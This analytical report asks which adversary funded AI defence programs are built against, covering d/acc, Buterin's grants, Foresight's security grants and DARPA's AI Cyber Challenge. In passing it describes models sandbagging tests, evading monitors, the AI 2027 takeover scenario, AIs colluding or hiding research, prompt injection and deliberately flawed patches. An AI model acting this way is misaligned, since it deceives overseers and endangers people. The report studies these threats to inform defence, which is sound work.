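# Which threats funded AI defence programs are built to meet: human misuse or misaligned AI

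## How can one tell which adversary a defence is built for?

Advanced AI systems can write software, find flaws in it and answer expert questions in biology. Governments, foundations and AI companies now pay for technology to protect society from harm those abilities could cause. They fund automatic repair of software, code with a mathematical proof of its correctness, early detection of new pathogens, and institutions that can keep working through a disruption. The sums vary enormously. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, lists both a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI for research on societal resilience and a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation to causes that include technical solutions to AI resilience.

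Funding for AI defence may be meant to address two different dangers. A criminal gang or a hostile state may use an AI system as a tool, or an AI system may itself do harm in pursuit of ends that neither its developers nor its users intended. Researchers call such a system misaligned. The danger a funder has in mind affects what the money buys. A passport check, for example, is a sensible obstacle to a gang but may be irrelevant to a misaligned system, which might never need to show a passport. A program's name seldom makes clear which danger it is meant to address.

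### What a threat model contains

Security engineers approach the question with a threat model, which states what needs protection, who might attack it, what abilities and access the attacker has, and what routes the attack could take. In a hospital, the asset might be patient records and the adversary a ransomware gang, which locks files and sells the key. The gang's abilities are its skill, money and tools. Its access is where it starts, either on the open internet or already inside the hospital's network with a nurse's password. The routes of attack run from that starting point to the records. If the starting point changes, the hospital needs different defences, even though the gang and the records are the same.

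The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of a system, a piece of data or an environment. Lamine Aouad summarises NIST's step-by-step procedure on the website of IriusRisk, a threat-modelling company. Engineers describe the system and the data they care about, select the routes of attack to include, describe the controls against those routes, and analyse the result. Nobody then designs defences against the routes they leave out.

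The scheme also fits an adversary that is not a person, if propensity replaces intent. *6 key elements of a threat model*, from the training company Infosec Institute, breaks a threat into hostile intent, capability and opportunity. Bengio and colleagues give nearly the same list for "loss of control", the usual name for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Their list is sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system access. An engineer can therefore write a threat model for an AI system without first deciding whether it wants anything. But Bengio and colleagues count the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control, so a funder who wants to name a misaligned AI as the adversary has much less to copy from than one who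 names ransomware gangs.

Nuclear security has an unusually strict version of the practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises states to base their protection of nuclear material on a threat assessment or a "design basis threat". The IAEA's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* defines the latter as a description of the abilities of insiders and outsiders who might try to steal material or commit sabotage. State authorities gather intelligence, judge how credible it is, identify possible adversaries and pass the resulting description to the operator. The operator designs the protection to meet that description, and evaluators use the same description to judge the protection. The adversaries are all people, with terrorists and other criminals as the outsiders and those with authorised access as the insiders.

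The IAEA states in *Design Basis Threat Helps to Strengthen Physical Protection Systems* that a design basis threat is not a statement about actual, prevailing threats. By the same reasoning, a funder who builds a defence against criminals is not claiming that they are a more likely threat than a misaligned AI.

### Four sources of harm

Four labels cover most of the threats an AI defence fund might aim to address. The right-hand column gives the nearest heading in the *International AI Safety Report*. In that report, Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and warn that these categories overlap and are not exhaustive.

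| Label | Meaning | Nearest heading in the Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Human misuse | A person, group or state intends the harm and uses AI as a tool | Malicious use: criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Misaligned AI | An AI system pursues ends its developers and users did not intend, and acts harmfully without a human directing it | Malfunctions, under loss of control |
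| Accident or institutional failure | No adversary: error, over-reliance, poor oversight, bad interaction between systems | Malfunctions, under reliability; part of systemic risks |
| Any source | The defence works the same way whatever the origin of the harm | None; the cross-cutting resilience measures come closest |

"Any source" is strictly a property of the defence. A defence is actor-agnostic if it works the same way whoever or whatever attacks. Removing a flaw from a program is the clearest example, since neither a spy agency nor an AI agent can exploit a flaw that no longer exists. One can check for this property by swapping one attacker for another with the same abilities and starting point, and seeing whether any step of the defence changes. The abilities and starting point must match because a stronger attacker, or one that starts inside the network, may find some other flaw. An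 actor-agnostic defence can therefore still fail against a more capable attacker.

The fit with the Safety Report is awkward in one place, because the report classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside fabricated information and faulty code. For a defender, these have little in common. Faulty code does not adapt to defences, whereas NIST's catalogue of threats, which the internet-naming body ICANN reproduces in *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, includes adversaries who study an organisation's protective measures and adapt their attacks to them.

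AI systems have shown early forms of such adaptation in experiments. Bengio and colleagues describe models that scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. They also report that penalising a model for evading oversight can lead it to produce outputs that the monitor misses. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from a meeting of scientists, developers and officials, called behaviour that undermines control a major challenge to safety testing in practice. These findings are reason enough to class a misaligned system as an adversary rather than a source of accidents like faulty code.

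In the kind of lost control that the Safety Report calls passive, people hand so many decisions to AI that they can no longer control what happens. This kind belongs with the accidents, because it can happen without any system working against people. Job losses, which the Report places among systemic risks, do not fit any of the labels well.

### Restraining an AI and protecting third parties

Defenders can change or restrain an AI system by training it differently, monitoring its reasoning or limiting what it may do, or they can protect the people and institutions it might hurt without changing the system. The 2025 edition of the Singapore agenda covered risk assessment, development and control. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a separate fourth area, which they describe as preparing and hardening societal systems for failures and misuse.

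In the Safety Report's glossary, Bengio and colleagues define defensive technologies as those that reduce the risks of another technology without modifying it. On that basis, a defensive-technology program funds, by grant, prize or contract, new tools or methods that protect third parties from harm done with or by AI and leave that AI unmodified. Software repair, pathogen detection and the screening of DNA orders all count. So does an AI system that finds and fixes software flaws, because it changes the vulnerable software and not the attacker's model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests and testing a model for dangerous abilities before release do not count. Buying ordinary antivirus licences does not count either, because it pays for no new technology.

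Hard cases arise where a tool sits between the AI and the world. It helps to ask whose machine it runs on. A filter that a developer wraps around its own agent restrains the agent; a filter that a bank runs on incoming requests protects the bank. Identity credentials for AI agents, which the Singapore Consensus treats under societal resilience, come out closer to restraint, because they work only if the agent carries them. (Some popular agent systems already disregard the files in which websites give instructions to automated visitors, as Bengio and colleagues note.)

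Programs that restrain AI should still be recorded, but separately, because worry about misaligned AI tends to lead to programs of this kind. The Singapore Consensus lists faster patching among its priorities against cyber misuse and screening DNA orders among those against biological weapons, both of which strengthen something outside the AI. Its priorities for loss of control are better evaluations, checks on AI systems that supervise other AI systems, reasoning that humans can read, and ways for authorities to know what developers run internally. Apart from incident reporting, which it recommends in every area, none of the loss-of-control priorities strengthens the outside world.

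The Safety Report's table of resilience measures similarly has rows for biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, and synthetic media and manipulation, but none for loss of control. Its cross-cutting row, though, includes human-in-the-loop design, which keeps essential functions running when AI systems fail because of attacks, errors or unexpected behaviour. A low count of defences against misaligned AI may therefore be due as much to a division of labour as to neglect.

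### Stated, assumed and tested adversaries

One can record three adversaries for each program. The stated adversary is the one the funder names. The assumed adversary is the one the designers presuppose, whether or not they wrote it down. The tested adversary is the person or system the testers use to attack the tool. At a nuclear site the three should be the same, because design and evaluation rely on a single written description of the adversary. Grant-making does not routinely require a shared description, so the three can differ without anybody noticing.

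The passages that bind applicants, such as scope and scoring criteria, are better evidence of the stated adversary than the preamble. Terminology can also imply a particular adversary. Bengio and colleagues, writing about cyber misuse, describe "threat models" as ways to anticipate how attackers might use AI. A funder who asks for threat models in that sense assumes an attacker who uses AI, which in practice means a person or an organisation.

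The assumed adversary has to be inferred from how the defence works. If a tool asks for a passport or relies on fear of prison, its designers assumed a human adversary. The tested adversary can be found in accounts of trials and exercises, but that entry will often be blank because Bengio and colleagues judge current resilience efforts uneven and largely untested. An exercise in which staff direct an AI agent to attack counts as a test against human misuse with AI tools. It provides information about what an AI can do, but the agent starts where staff put it, which may be very different from where a misaligned system would start, such as inside its own developer's network.

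Many cases are mixed, so a count needs a rule for them. If a person intends the harm, the case counts as human misuse, however much of the work the AI does. This includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page to turn someone else's AI agent against its user. It also includes a person deliberately instructing an AI system to escape human control, which the Safety Report discusses alongside misalignment. The label fits that case least well, because the system may keep acting long after the person has lost control of it, and the record should note this.

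When a funder names several sources of harm, the record lists all of them, and the main label is the source that most of the program's requirements and tests address. If misaligned AI appears only once, in a list of worries, it is recorded but isn't the main label. Any total should count programs that only mention misaligned AI separately from those mainly aimed at it.

Some funders name no adversary or mention only "AI risks". The stated entry is then "none", regardless of the funder's reputation. The main label depends on how the defence works. A defence that passes the swap test is labelled actor-agnostic. One that works only against a human adversary is labelled human misuse and marked as an inference. If the description doesn't give enough detail to tell, the label is "unclear".

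### An invented example

Imagine a foundation that opens a fund for screening orders of dangerous materials. In the call for proposals, its staff cite the threat of criminals using AI to plan a poisoning. The winning team builds a tool for suppliers that compares each order with a list of dangerous substances and checks each customer, who must show an identity document and match a photograph. To test the tool, a dozen of the team's staff pose as buyers, some with forged papers, and see who gets through.

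The stated adversary is a criminal, and so is the tested adversary, played by staff. The assumed adversary differs between the two checks. The list check works against any actor because it flags a listed substance no matter who orders it, but the identity check assumes a human customer. A misaligned AI system could order through a laboratory where it already handles the purchasing, and the identity check would then find a real person with genuine papers. The main label is therefore human misuse, with a note that the list check would work against any source. If the foundation's staff had written "criminals or rogue AI systems" and changed nothing else, only the stated adversary would differ.

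Real measures have the same two parts. The Safety Report lists both DNA-order screening and know-your-customer checks as measures against AI-enabled biological attack. A check that assumes a human customer can still hinder an AI. Bengio and colleagues report, on evidence from before December 2025, that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. The label records which adversary the designers had in mind but does not show how well the tool would work against any other.

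### Limits of reading published texts

Calls for proposals are meant to persuade researchers to apply and ministers or donors to keep paying. That is partly why they cover dangers in the news, and they may omit an unfashionable danger even though the engineers plan for it. Grant titles are even weaker evidence. A project called "Resilient infrastructure for the AI era" could be an intrusion detector or a survey of civil servants, and a research group may have renamed an old project to suit the call. Final reports and test results, where funders release them, are better evidence about the work.

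Secrecy also makes the intended adversary hard to identify. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear power plants to defend against set design basis threats, but it acknowledges in *Threat Assessment* that most of its threat analysis is not public. Defence agencies and biosecurity bodies may well withhold as much. If a program's public documents don't mention misaligned AI, its planners may still have considered it.

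## Which threats do d/acc and the grants it inspired address?

The term d/acc comes from Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he urged engineers to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves and to be wary of those that help attackers. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. "Differential" refers to differential technology development, the effective altruism movement's older idea of promoting protective technologies and discouraging dangerous ones.

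Buterin puts more weight on decentralisation than the effective altruists did. He distrusts plans that give a small group extreme and opaque power and hope the group will use it wisely, and he prefers defences that work without a large central operator. One of his models is Switzerland, where he argues that the mountains help a very decentralised government survive by making the country hard to invade. Over-powerful governments and companies have therefore been among d/acc's adversaries from the start.

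### Four kinds of defence

Buterin sorts defences into physical, biological, cyber and informational. He calls a defence cyber when reasonable people easily agree who the attacker is, as when someone breaks into a cryptocurrency wallet, and informational when they may not, as with a disputed claim on social media. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) later matched three of the four kinds to ways an AI might take over the world.

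| Defence | Buterin's examples | Sources of harm he named in 2023 | AI takeover route he matched to it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Resilient infrastructure, satellite internet, self-sufficient settlements | War, disasters on Earth | None |
| Biological | Cleaner air, cheap tests, fast vaccines | Nature, laboratory leaks, people who engineer viruses | The AI creates a plague |
| Cyber | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems, cryptography | Thieves, spammers, operators of central choke points | The AI hacks computers |
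| Informational | Crowd-sourced fact checks, prediction markets, scam warnings | Scammers, people who spread falsehoods | The AI persuades people to trust it or to distrust each other |

The 2023 column includes no AI acting on its own, although Buterin's essay from that year discusses at length the danger that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone. After listing his defences, he concedes that they do not yet address superintelligence. He proposes to address it by tying humans and machines more closely together, first with tools that take human feedback at every step and later with brain-computer interfaces.

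The 2025 column responded to a criticism from AI safety researchers, which Buterin called the most compelling he had heard. They argued that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which would leave too little time to build all these defences, so somebody also had to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin offered two ways to gain time. The first was legal liability for harm done with AI. He suggested extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over on its way to a catastrophe, to give them a financial reason to secure it. The second was a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that stops it from running unless three international bodies sign off every week. The chip would restrain AI, so it is not a defensive technology in the sense used here. Buterin regarded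 both measures as stopgaps that would give people time to build the defences, which he saw as the more stable protection.

In the same essay, Buterin says militaries are the actors most likely to be responsible for a superintelligence disaster, because they are willing to do frightening things and make mistakes easily. This combines human misuse, such as a general ordering an AI to attack, with misalignment, such as an army losing control of its AI. He may not need to separate the two for his purposes, since he wants defences that work without assuming that either good people or good AIs are in charge.

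### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI. In its worse ending, the misaligned AIs of the leading American and Chinese companies, OpenBrain and DeepCent, make a deal that leaves an AI called Consensus-1 in control. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. The threat in this ending is clearly misaligned AI rather than human misuse. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepts most of the story for the sake of argument but disputes the ending.

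Buterin starts by assuming that progress would not be confined to one side. In the story, cancer and ageing are cured by 2029, yet everyone except the leading AI defends themselves about as well as people do today. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

He then argues that such equipment could stop a plague. A disease's R0 is the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune, and an outbreak shrinks once new infections per case fall below one. Buterin estimates that better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplying these gives 18, within his range of 10 to 20, and he thinks that would be enough to stop even measles.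 He offers the factors as rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures don't overlap. They might, since a person who stays at home after a warning gets no benefit from the filter at the office. He also expects continuous sequencing of genetic material from the environment to reveal an unknown virus before it has reached everyone unnoticed.

Buterin says these measures work only if three conditions hold. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to switch off everyone's defences by hacking them, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on what governments choose over the next few years. Most of the remaining argument is about the other two.

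Buterin believes defenders will have the advantage over hackers in the long run. If only an attacker has a superintelligent bug finder, the attacker will find many flaws. But once such tools are openly available, developers can use them to find and fix flaws before releasing their code. He expects some bugs to survive where human intentions are hard to specify or where security matters little, but not in the systems that keep people alive. Part of his evidence is a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, from a survey by an AI research tool. That is weak support for such a large claim, and he acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most security experts.

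He recommends countering persuasion with a less uniform media landscape and a personal AI that runs on the user's device and works in the user's interest. Someone facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an AI only slightly less capable. If time is short, he would settle for giving these tools to politicians, civil servants and key programmers.

Under the last premise, the defences needn't win a war, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. Buterin admits that his biological arguments don't cover mosquito-sized drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules, though he doubts that either could bring a sudden, complete victory. He calls the whole argument speculative. He concludes that funders should favour protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep")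 over hunting down every attacker, since a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack.

### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo (2025) replied to the essay the next day on the forum LessWrong, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agrees that real events would probably be messier than his story and that longer timelines would leave more room for defensive technology. He also accepts that an aligned rival AI could foil any particular plan of attack if it prepared in time.

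He objects that no such rival exists in the story. Nobody in that ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there are no loyal assistants to hand out. The leading companies absorb or crush their competitors, so the inventions of 2028 and 2029 come almost entirely from misaligned systems. Those systems could cure cancer and still neglect the filters and sensors that would get in their way. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, makes the same point in the comments and adds that having more companies might not help, because they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

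Buterin had raised a version of this problem in 2023, when he doubted that a balance among many superintelligent AIs would last, because the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead very quickly. In his reply to *AI 2027*, he says defence is unrealistic if nobody roughly keeps up with the leading actor. The two men agree about what would happen with or without a trustworthy runner-up, but disagree about whether there will be one. That depends far more on how AI companies develop than on air filters or secure code.

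Kokotajlo thinks aligned AIs six months behind the frontier would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of it, but he expects the extra work of aligning an AI to take a company longer than that. Tom Davidson, a researcher who defends parts of Buterin's case in the comments, replies that a takeover and the spread of physical infrastructure would both take years, so a six-month delay seems tolerable.

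Davidson also doubts that an AI could hold back defensive research without being noticed. Employees could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. If the AI's list left out a good idea, employees would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo answers that people seldom agree on what a missing project means. He compares this to the public's view of OpenAI today. Outsiders can name reforms the company should make, but its failure to make them convinces hardly anyone that it is malicious. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, objects that employees united behind defensive work would have far more influence over their AI than a few critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepts this but says he had pictured company leaders who trust the AI and a few junior staff who don't.

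Several misaligned AIs might also work together. Finnveden expects that they could overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asks why none of them would side with humans and inform on the others for a reward, given that human legal institutions could make the offer credible. Finnveden favours offering such deals but doubts that people would offer enough, or that they could still judge which AI was telling the truth once the systems were far more intelligent than humans.

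Even defences that work as intended may not decide the larger contest. Kokotajlo accepts that Buterin's three conditions could prevent a sudden, total victory. But he argues that if France had a power grid and networks that no AI could hack, it would still face an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had not yet read Buterin's essay, questions whether societies prepare in advance at all. He asks why, if defensive AI tends to stay ahead, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis.

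The objection about who builds the defences applies mainly to those that need a future AI to design them honestly, such as a vaccine pipeline or bug finder that depends on the most advanced AI of 2029. Most of Buterin's more ambitious ideas are of this kind. Air filters that a school installs today avoid this problem, but an AI could still plan around them. One commenter, Viliam, imagines an AI poisoning the drinking water and sending drones at the same time as it releases a virus.

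Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a version of the scenario in which misaligned AIs have won the trust of political and corporate leaders but still fail to take over. By October 2025 Buterin had not commented in the LessWrong discussion. Another forum user, shanzson, responded to the challenge with a version inspired by Buterin's views.

Since then Buterin has also discussed how AI should be designed. In February 2026 he criticised a developer's autonomous agent because it lengthened the "feedback distance" between humans and AI, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026). That concern is close to misalignment, but the remedy is to build AI differently. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination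 without taking away people's freedom. This term does not specify who or what the attacker is.

### Buterin's donations

Buterin began funding defensive technology before he coined the term d/acc. In 2021, a large windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu paid for two organisations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. CryptoRelief responded to the immediate Covid crisis and later turned to building up medical research in India. Balvi supports ambitious projects to detect, prevent and treat Covid and other airborne diseases, and requires them to be open source. In his 2023 essay, Buterin gives no sums for either organisation, but he lists work on germ-killing ultraviolet light, air filtering in India, Sri Lanka and the United States, very cheap molecular tests, the vaccine projects RaDVaC and PopVax, and EPIWATCH, which looks for early signs of epidemics in public data.

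The stated threat is airborne disease. Buterin wants a world better hardened against pandemics "both natural and artificial", and most of the devices presuppose no particular attacker, since a filter removes a virus in the same way whoever released it. No test against an adversary is recorded, though a filter hardly needs one. Balvi's work on air, tests and vaccines likewise doesn't depend on who or what caused an outbreak, but Covid, not AI, was the reason for it. In 2025 Buterin presented the same kinds of equipment as a defence against Consensus-1.

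### A founder program and the crypto grant rounds

Entrepreneur First, a company that backs aspiring founders, runs a program called def/acc. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, promoted it on its podcast alongside an interview with Buterin. Participants receive a stipend for twelve weeks and may receive an investment of $250,000. The investment is not a grant, so at most the stipend fits this report's definition of a defensive-technology program. The program's name commits founders to defence without specifying an attacker, and the program can't specify one for each company in advance because it pays people while they are still deciding what to build. This report therefore lists the stated adversary as "none" and the main label as "unclear". Identifying the assumed and tested adversaries would require looking at the individual companies.

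In his January 2025 essay, Buterin proposes paying for d/acc work that has no business model with the methods crypto communities use to fund projects that benefit everyone. The best known is quadratic funding, used in the Gitcoin Grants rounds, where a shared pool tops up donations and a project with many small donors receives more than a project with a few large ones. Donors decide project by project, so nobody has to write a threat model. While advising Gitcoin, Buterin observed that a fully neutral system would fund both sides of a war. A neutral round may therefore fund defensive work without favouring it over offensive work. For the fifth round he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's share, but many participants hated it.

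In his newer mechanism, deep funding, jurors judge which of two projects contributes more to a given outcome, and by how much. Competing AI models extend the jurors' answers to thousands of other comparisons, and the final result combines the models that best match the jury. Here someone does have to specify the outcome, and it could include a threat. An organiser could ask which project does more to stop an AI from taking over hospital computers, or just which does more for Ethereum. Buterin presents the mechanism as suitable for d/acc but gives no example of a round with a named attacker.

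The d/acc community's events do little more to clarify which threats d/acc is meant to address. *d/acc Discovery Day*, the plan for a one-day session that Buterin helped organise at the Ethereum conference Devcon in 2024, lists themes including pandemic prevention, crypto as security technology, physical resilience and decentralised AI. Misaligned AI is not one of the themes, although a speaker could have raised it under several of them.

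### Foresight Institute's security grants

Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, runs a grant program much closer to Buterin's proposals, though its call doesn't use the term d/acc. The *Request for Proposals* asks for security technologies "designed to protect and defend civilization", starting with advanced AI systems and with nuclear, energy and other critical infrastructure. Like Buterin, Foresight wants to distribute trust and avoid an unhealthy concentration of control. It awards $4.5–5.5 million a year, typically in grants of $10,000 to over $300,000. In the version of the call online in October 2025, Foresight announced a change of focus and said it would fund only a few exceptional projects in the third-quarter round.

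Foresight's call covers three areas. The first is AI tools that find software flaws and test systems by attacking them. The second is formal verification and privacy-protecting cryptography for real systems. The third is computing infrastructure outside central control, including isolated environments that keep tamper-proof logs. Foresight describes these environments as a way to run AI securely in adversarial surroundings, so their purpose is to protect the AI from outside threats, though one could also use them to confine a dangerous AI.

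Foresight mostly describes the threat as "AI-supported" attack, which implies human misuse. It also notes that AI systems are becoming more autonomous, but concludes that they will give attackers more openings. The assumed adversary depends on the project. A mathematical proof that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw holds against any attacker, while a defence against tampering with AI models by people assumes human attackers. Foresight doesn't require applicants to test their tools against a specified adversary.

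Foresight gives four past projects as examples and mentions misalignment in describing one of them. The researchers on that project built realistic hacking exercises to measure how well language models can attack computer systems. Foresight says the work helps to quantify risks from "misaligned or criminal misuse" of advanced AI, which combines the two threats. The exercises don't separate them either, because they measure what a model can do when researchers set it a hacking task, but not whether it would attack without being told to. The project also tests AI models, so it isn't a defensive technology under the definition used here.

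In the other three examples, the adversary is either human or unspecified. One team wrote formal threat models for attacks on AI systems, such as inputs designed to fool a model and attempts to defeat the watermarks that identify its output. Another trained professionals to secure their companies' language-model services, using exercises that simulate an attacker. The third built a database of AI security incidents, and Foresight names no attacker for this project.

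The four examples Foresight chose are weak evidence about all its grants, and it may have backed other projects with misaligned AI in mind. But the call itself, which binds applicants more than the examples do, is also labelled mainly as human misuse, with misaligned AI recorded as a mention. The work on formal verification would be actor-agnostic if counted separately.

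## Whom do DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and later cyber-defence programs defend against?

The AI Cyber Challenge was a competition, held from 2023 to 2025, to build software that finds and repairs flaws in other software without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, and ARPA-H, a sister agency for health, organised it and awarded more than $29 million in prizes. AI companies have since started programs that pay for similar repairs on a much larger scale.

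Repairing a software flaw blocks its use by human and AI attackers alike. Which adversary a program plans for can still matter, because attackers can get in without using software flaws, and because someone has to decide who gets the repair tools and what to test them against.

### How the competition worked

Each team entered software called a cyber reasoning system. Forty-two teams competed for places in the final, and seven qualified at the semifinal in August 2024. DARPA announced the final results a year later at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the final from the teams' code, the organisers' database and discussions with the teams and organisers. Several of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, as do members of the winning team.

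The final simulated routine work on open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Each system received projects written in C or Java and had to search for flaws, either in the whole project, as a maintainer might before a new release, or only in a recent change. The 24 projects included curl, which transfers data over the internet, and several programs that matter to hospitals. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in them. They wrote most of these by hand, basing them on real past flaws, so that the answers would not be in the training data of the systems' language models.

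A system could earn points in four ways.

| Submission | What the system had to provide | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | An input that makes the program crash or misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A repair that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Assessment | A verdict on whether another tool's bug report is genuine | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A link between the proof, patch and report for the same flaw | Up to 7, with a penalty for a wrong link |

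Suppose a program sets aside space for a 16-character name and never checks the length. A system could prove the flaw by entering a 40-character name that crashes the program, then patch it by adding a length check. If it did both immediately, it would earn 2 points for the proof and 6 for the patch, plus a bonus for linking them. The points for a proof or patch fell over time, reaching half their initial value by the deadline.

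The organisers tested every patch against every team's crashing inputs, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input could fail. They also reduced the score for a project when too many submissions were wrong. A system that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%.

The systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models.

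### What decided the results

Five of the seven finalists combined two ways of finding flaws, fuzzing and language models. The other two relied on fuzzing to prove the flaws they found. Fuzzing, the older method, runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs to see whether any make it crash. It requires no understanding of the code, but it struggles when a program accepts only inputs that follow strict rules, as a PDF reader does. A language model can read the code, work out those rules and write an input meant to reach a suspected flaw.

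The teams also differed in how much they left to AI models. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, used models only for well-defined steps and avoided the most advanced models. Theori, a team of American and South Korean specialists, let AI agents run most of the process. Team Atlanta, with members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, ran many independent methods side by side, including eight patching agents.

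Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits scored 219.4 and Theori 210.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute the wide margin mainly to stability, because both rivals' systems stopped working partway through while Team Atlanta's kept scoring. Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions. Without that penalty, it would have placed second.

The researchers later tried basic tools on the same flaws under laboratory conditions. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63, and two simple patching agents repaired 31 and 33. They conclude that a system that applied such tools reliably in the competition would have finished in the top three. Language models did help, since the finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed.

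Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws, which would make the shares 77% and 61%, and later corrected the number. Its announcement still describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified", but 43 is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those the systems found. At the semifinal, the systems had found 37% of planted flaws and patched 25%.

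The finalists also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, with patches for 12. The later count may include discoveries that the organisers confirmed after the announcement. The top three teams received $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

### A test without an attacker

DARPA's stated adversary is human. When it announced the results, the agency referred to "malicious cyber actors" who exploit vulnerable software, and its director, Stephen Winchell, warned that adversaries use AI to amplify their attacks. DARPA (2025) described open-source software as a target for "actors around the world" when it released the scoring guide in March. That phrase is vaguer, but nothing around it suggests an AI acting on its own.

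The design requires only that a flaw exist. A system earned the same points for a patch regardless of who might have exploited the flaw, so the repairs pass the swap test.

The entry for the tested adversary is "none" because systems in the AI Cyber Challenge did not attack one another. Each worked in its own isolated network. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, automated systems attacked one another's software while defending their own. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future competition could have systems attack their competitors' patches.

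Because the systems faced no opponent, the results show how well they could repair code but not how the repairs would hold up against an attacker who adapts to them. A real attacker can read a newly published patch, work out which flaw it removes and attack organisations that have not installed it yet. The competition could not measure that danger because it did not follow patches after they passed their tests.

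The main label is actor-agnostic because all the scoring criteria and tests concern flaws rather than a particular kind of attacker. The stated threat is still human misuse.

### What a patch leaves open

Attackers don't need a software flaw if they can log in. They can get into a hospital's network by buying a nurse's password or persuading the help desk to reset it, but the AI Cyber Challenge covered neither method.

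Both routes matter for AI attackers as well. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that the agents combined previously unknown flaws with account credentials that had leaked onto the internet. A perfect cyber reasoning system could have removed the flaws, but the leaked credentials would still have worked.

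Compromised suppliers are a partial exception. A few of the planted flaws were backdoors, secret entrances that a programmer leaves on purpose. Some were easy to remove because they contained an obvious marker, but one in a Java project was disguised, and no finalist patched it. The exercise of checking each new change is also relevant to this threat, because a malicious contributor would try to add a backdoor in such a change. However, a supplier could publish clean code but distribute a program built from something else, and a system that reads only the published code would miss this.

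The competition also assumed that the AI repairing the software was aligned. All the finalists used language models, mostly commercial ones, and a misaligned model could write a patch that stops the known crash but leaves another way to exploit the flaw. Nobody has suggested that this happened in the competition, but unintentional mistakes of this kind were common in the researchers' laboratory tests. When they had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, patch the planted flaws, human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 patches that had passed every automatic check. Automatic checks would therefore be a weak safeguard against a model that wrote such patches deliberately.

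Kokotajlo's objection to Buterin's plans therefore applies to patches too, since their users depend on whoever or whatever wrote them.

### The released systems

All seven finalists agreed to make their systems open source. Four did so on the day of the results, and Winchell said this made the tools available to defenders immediately. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that brought the technology into software used in critical infrastructure.

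Zhang and colleagues describe slower progress in their 2026 analysis. All the systems were public by then, but they had been built for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per project. Many open-source maintainers work alone or in small teams and need something cheap that runs on a single machine. They also need a standard way to connect these systems to their projects and handle the resulting patches. A follow-up project, OSS-CRS, has begun to address these needs.

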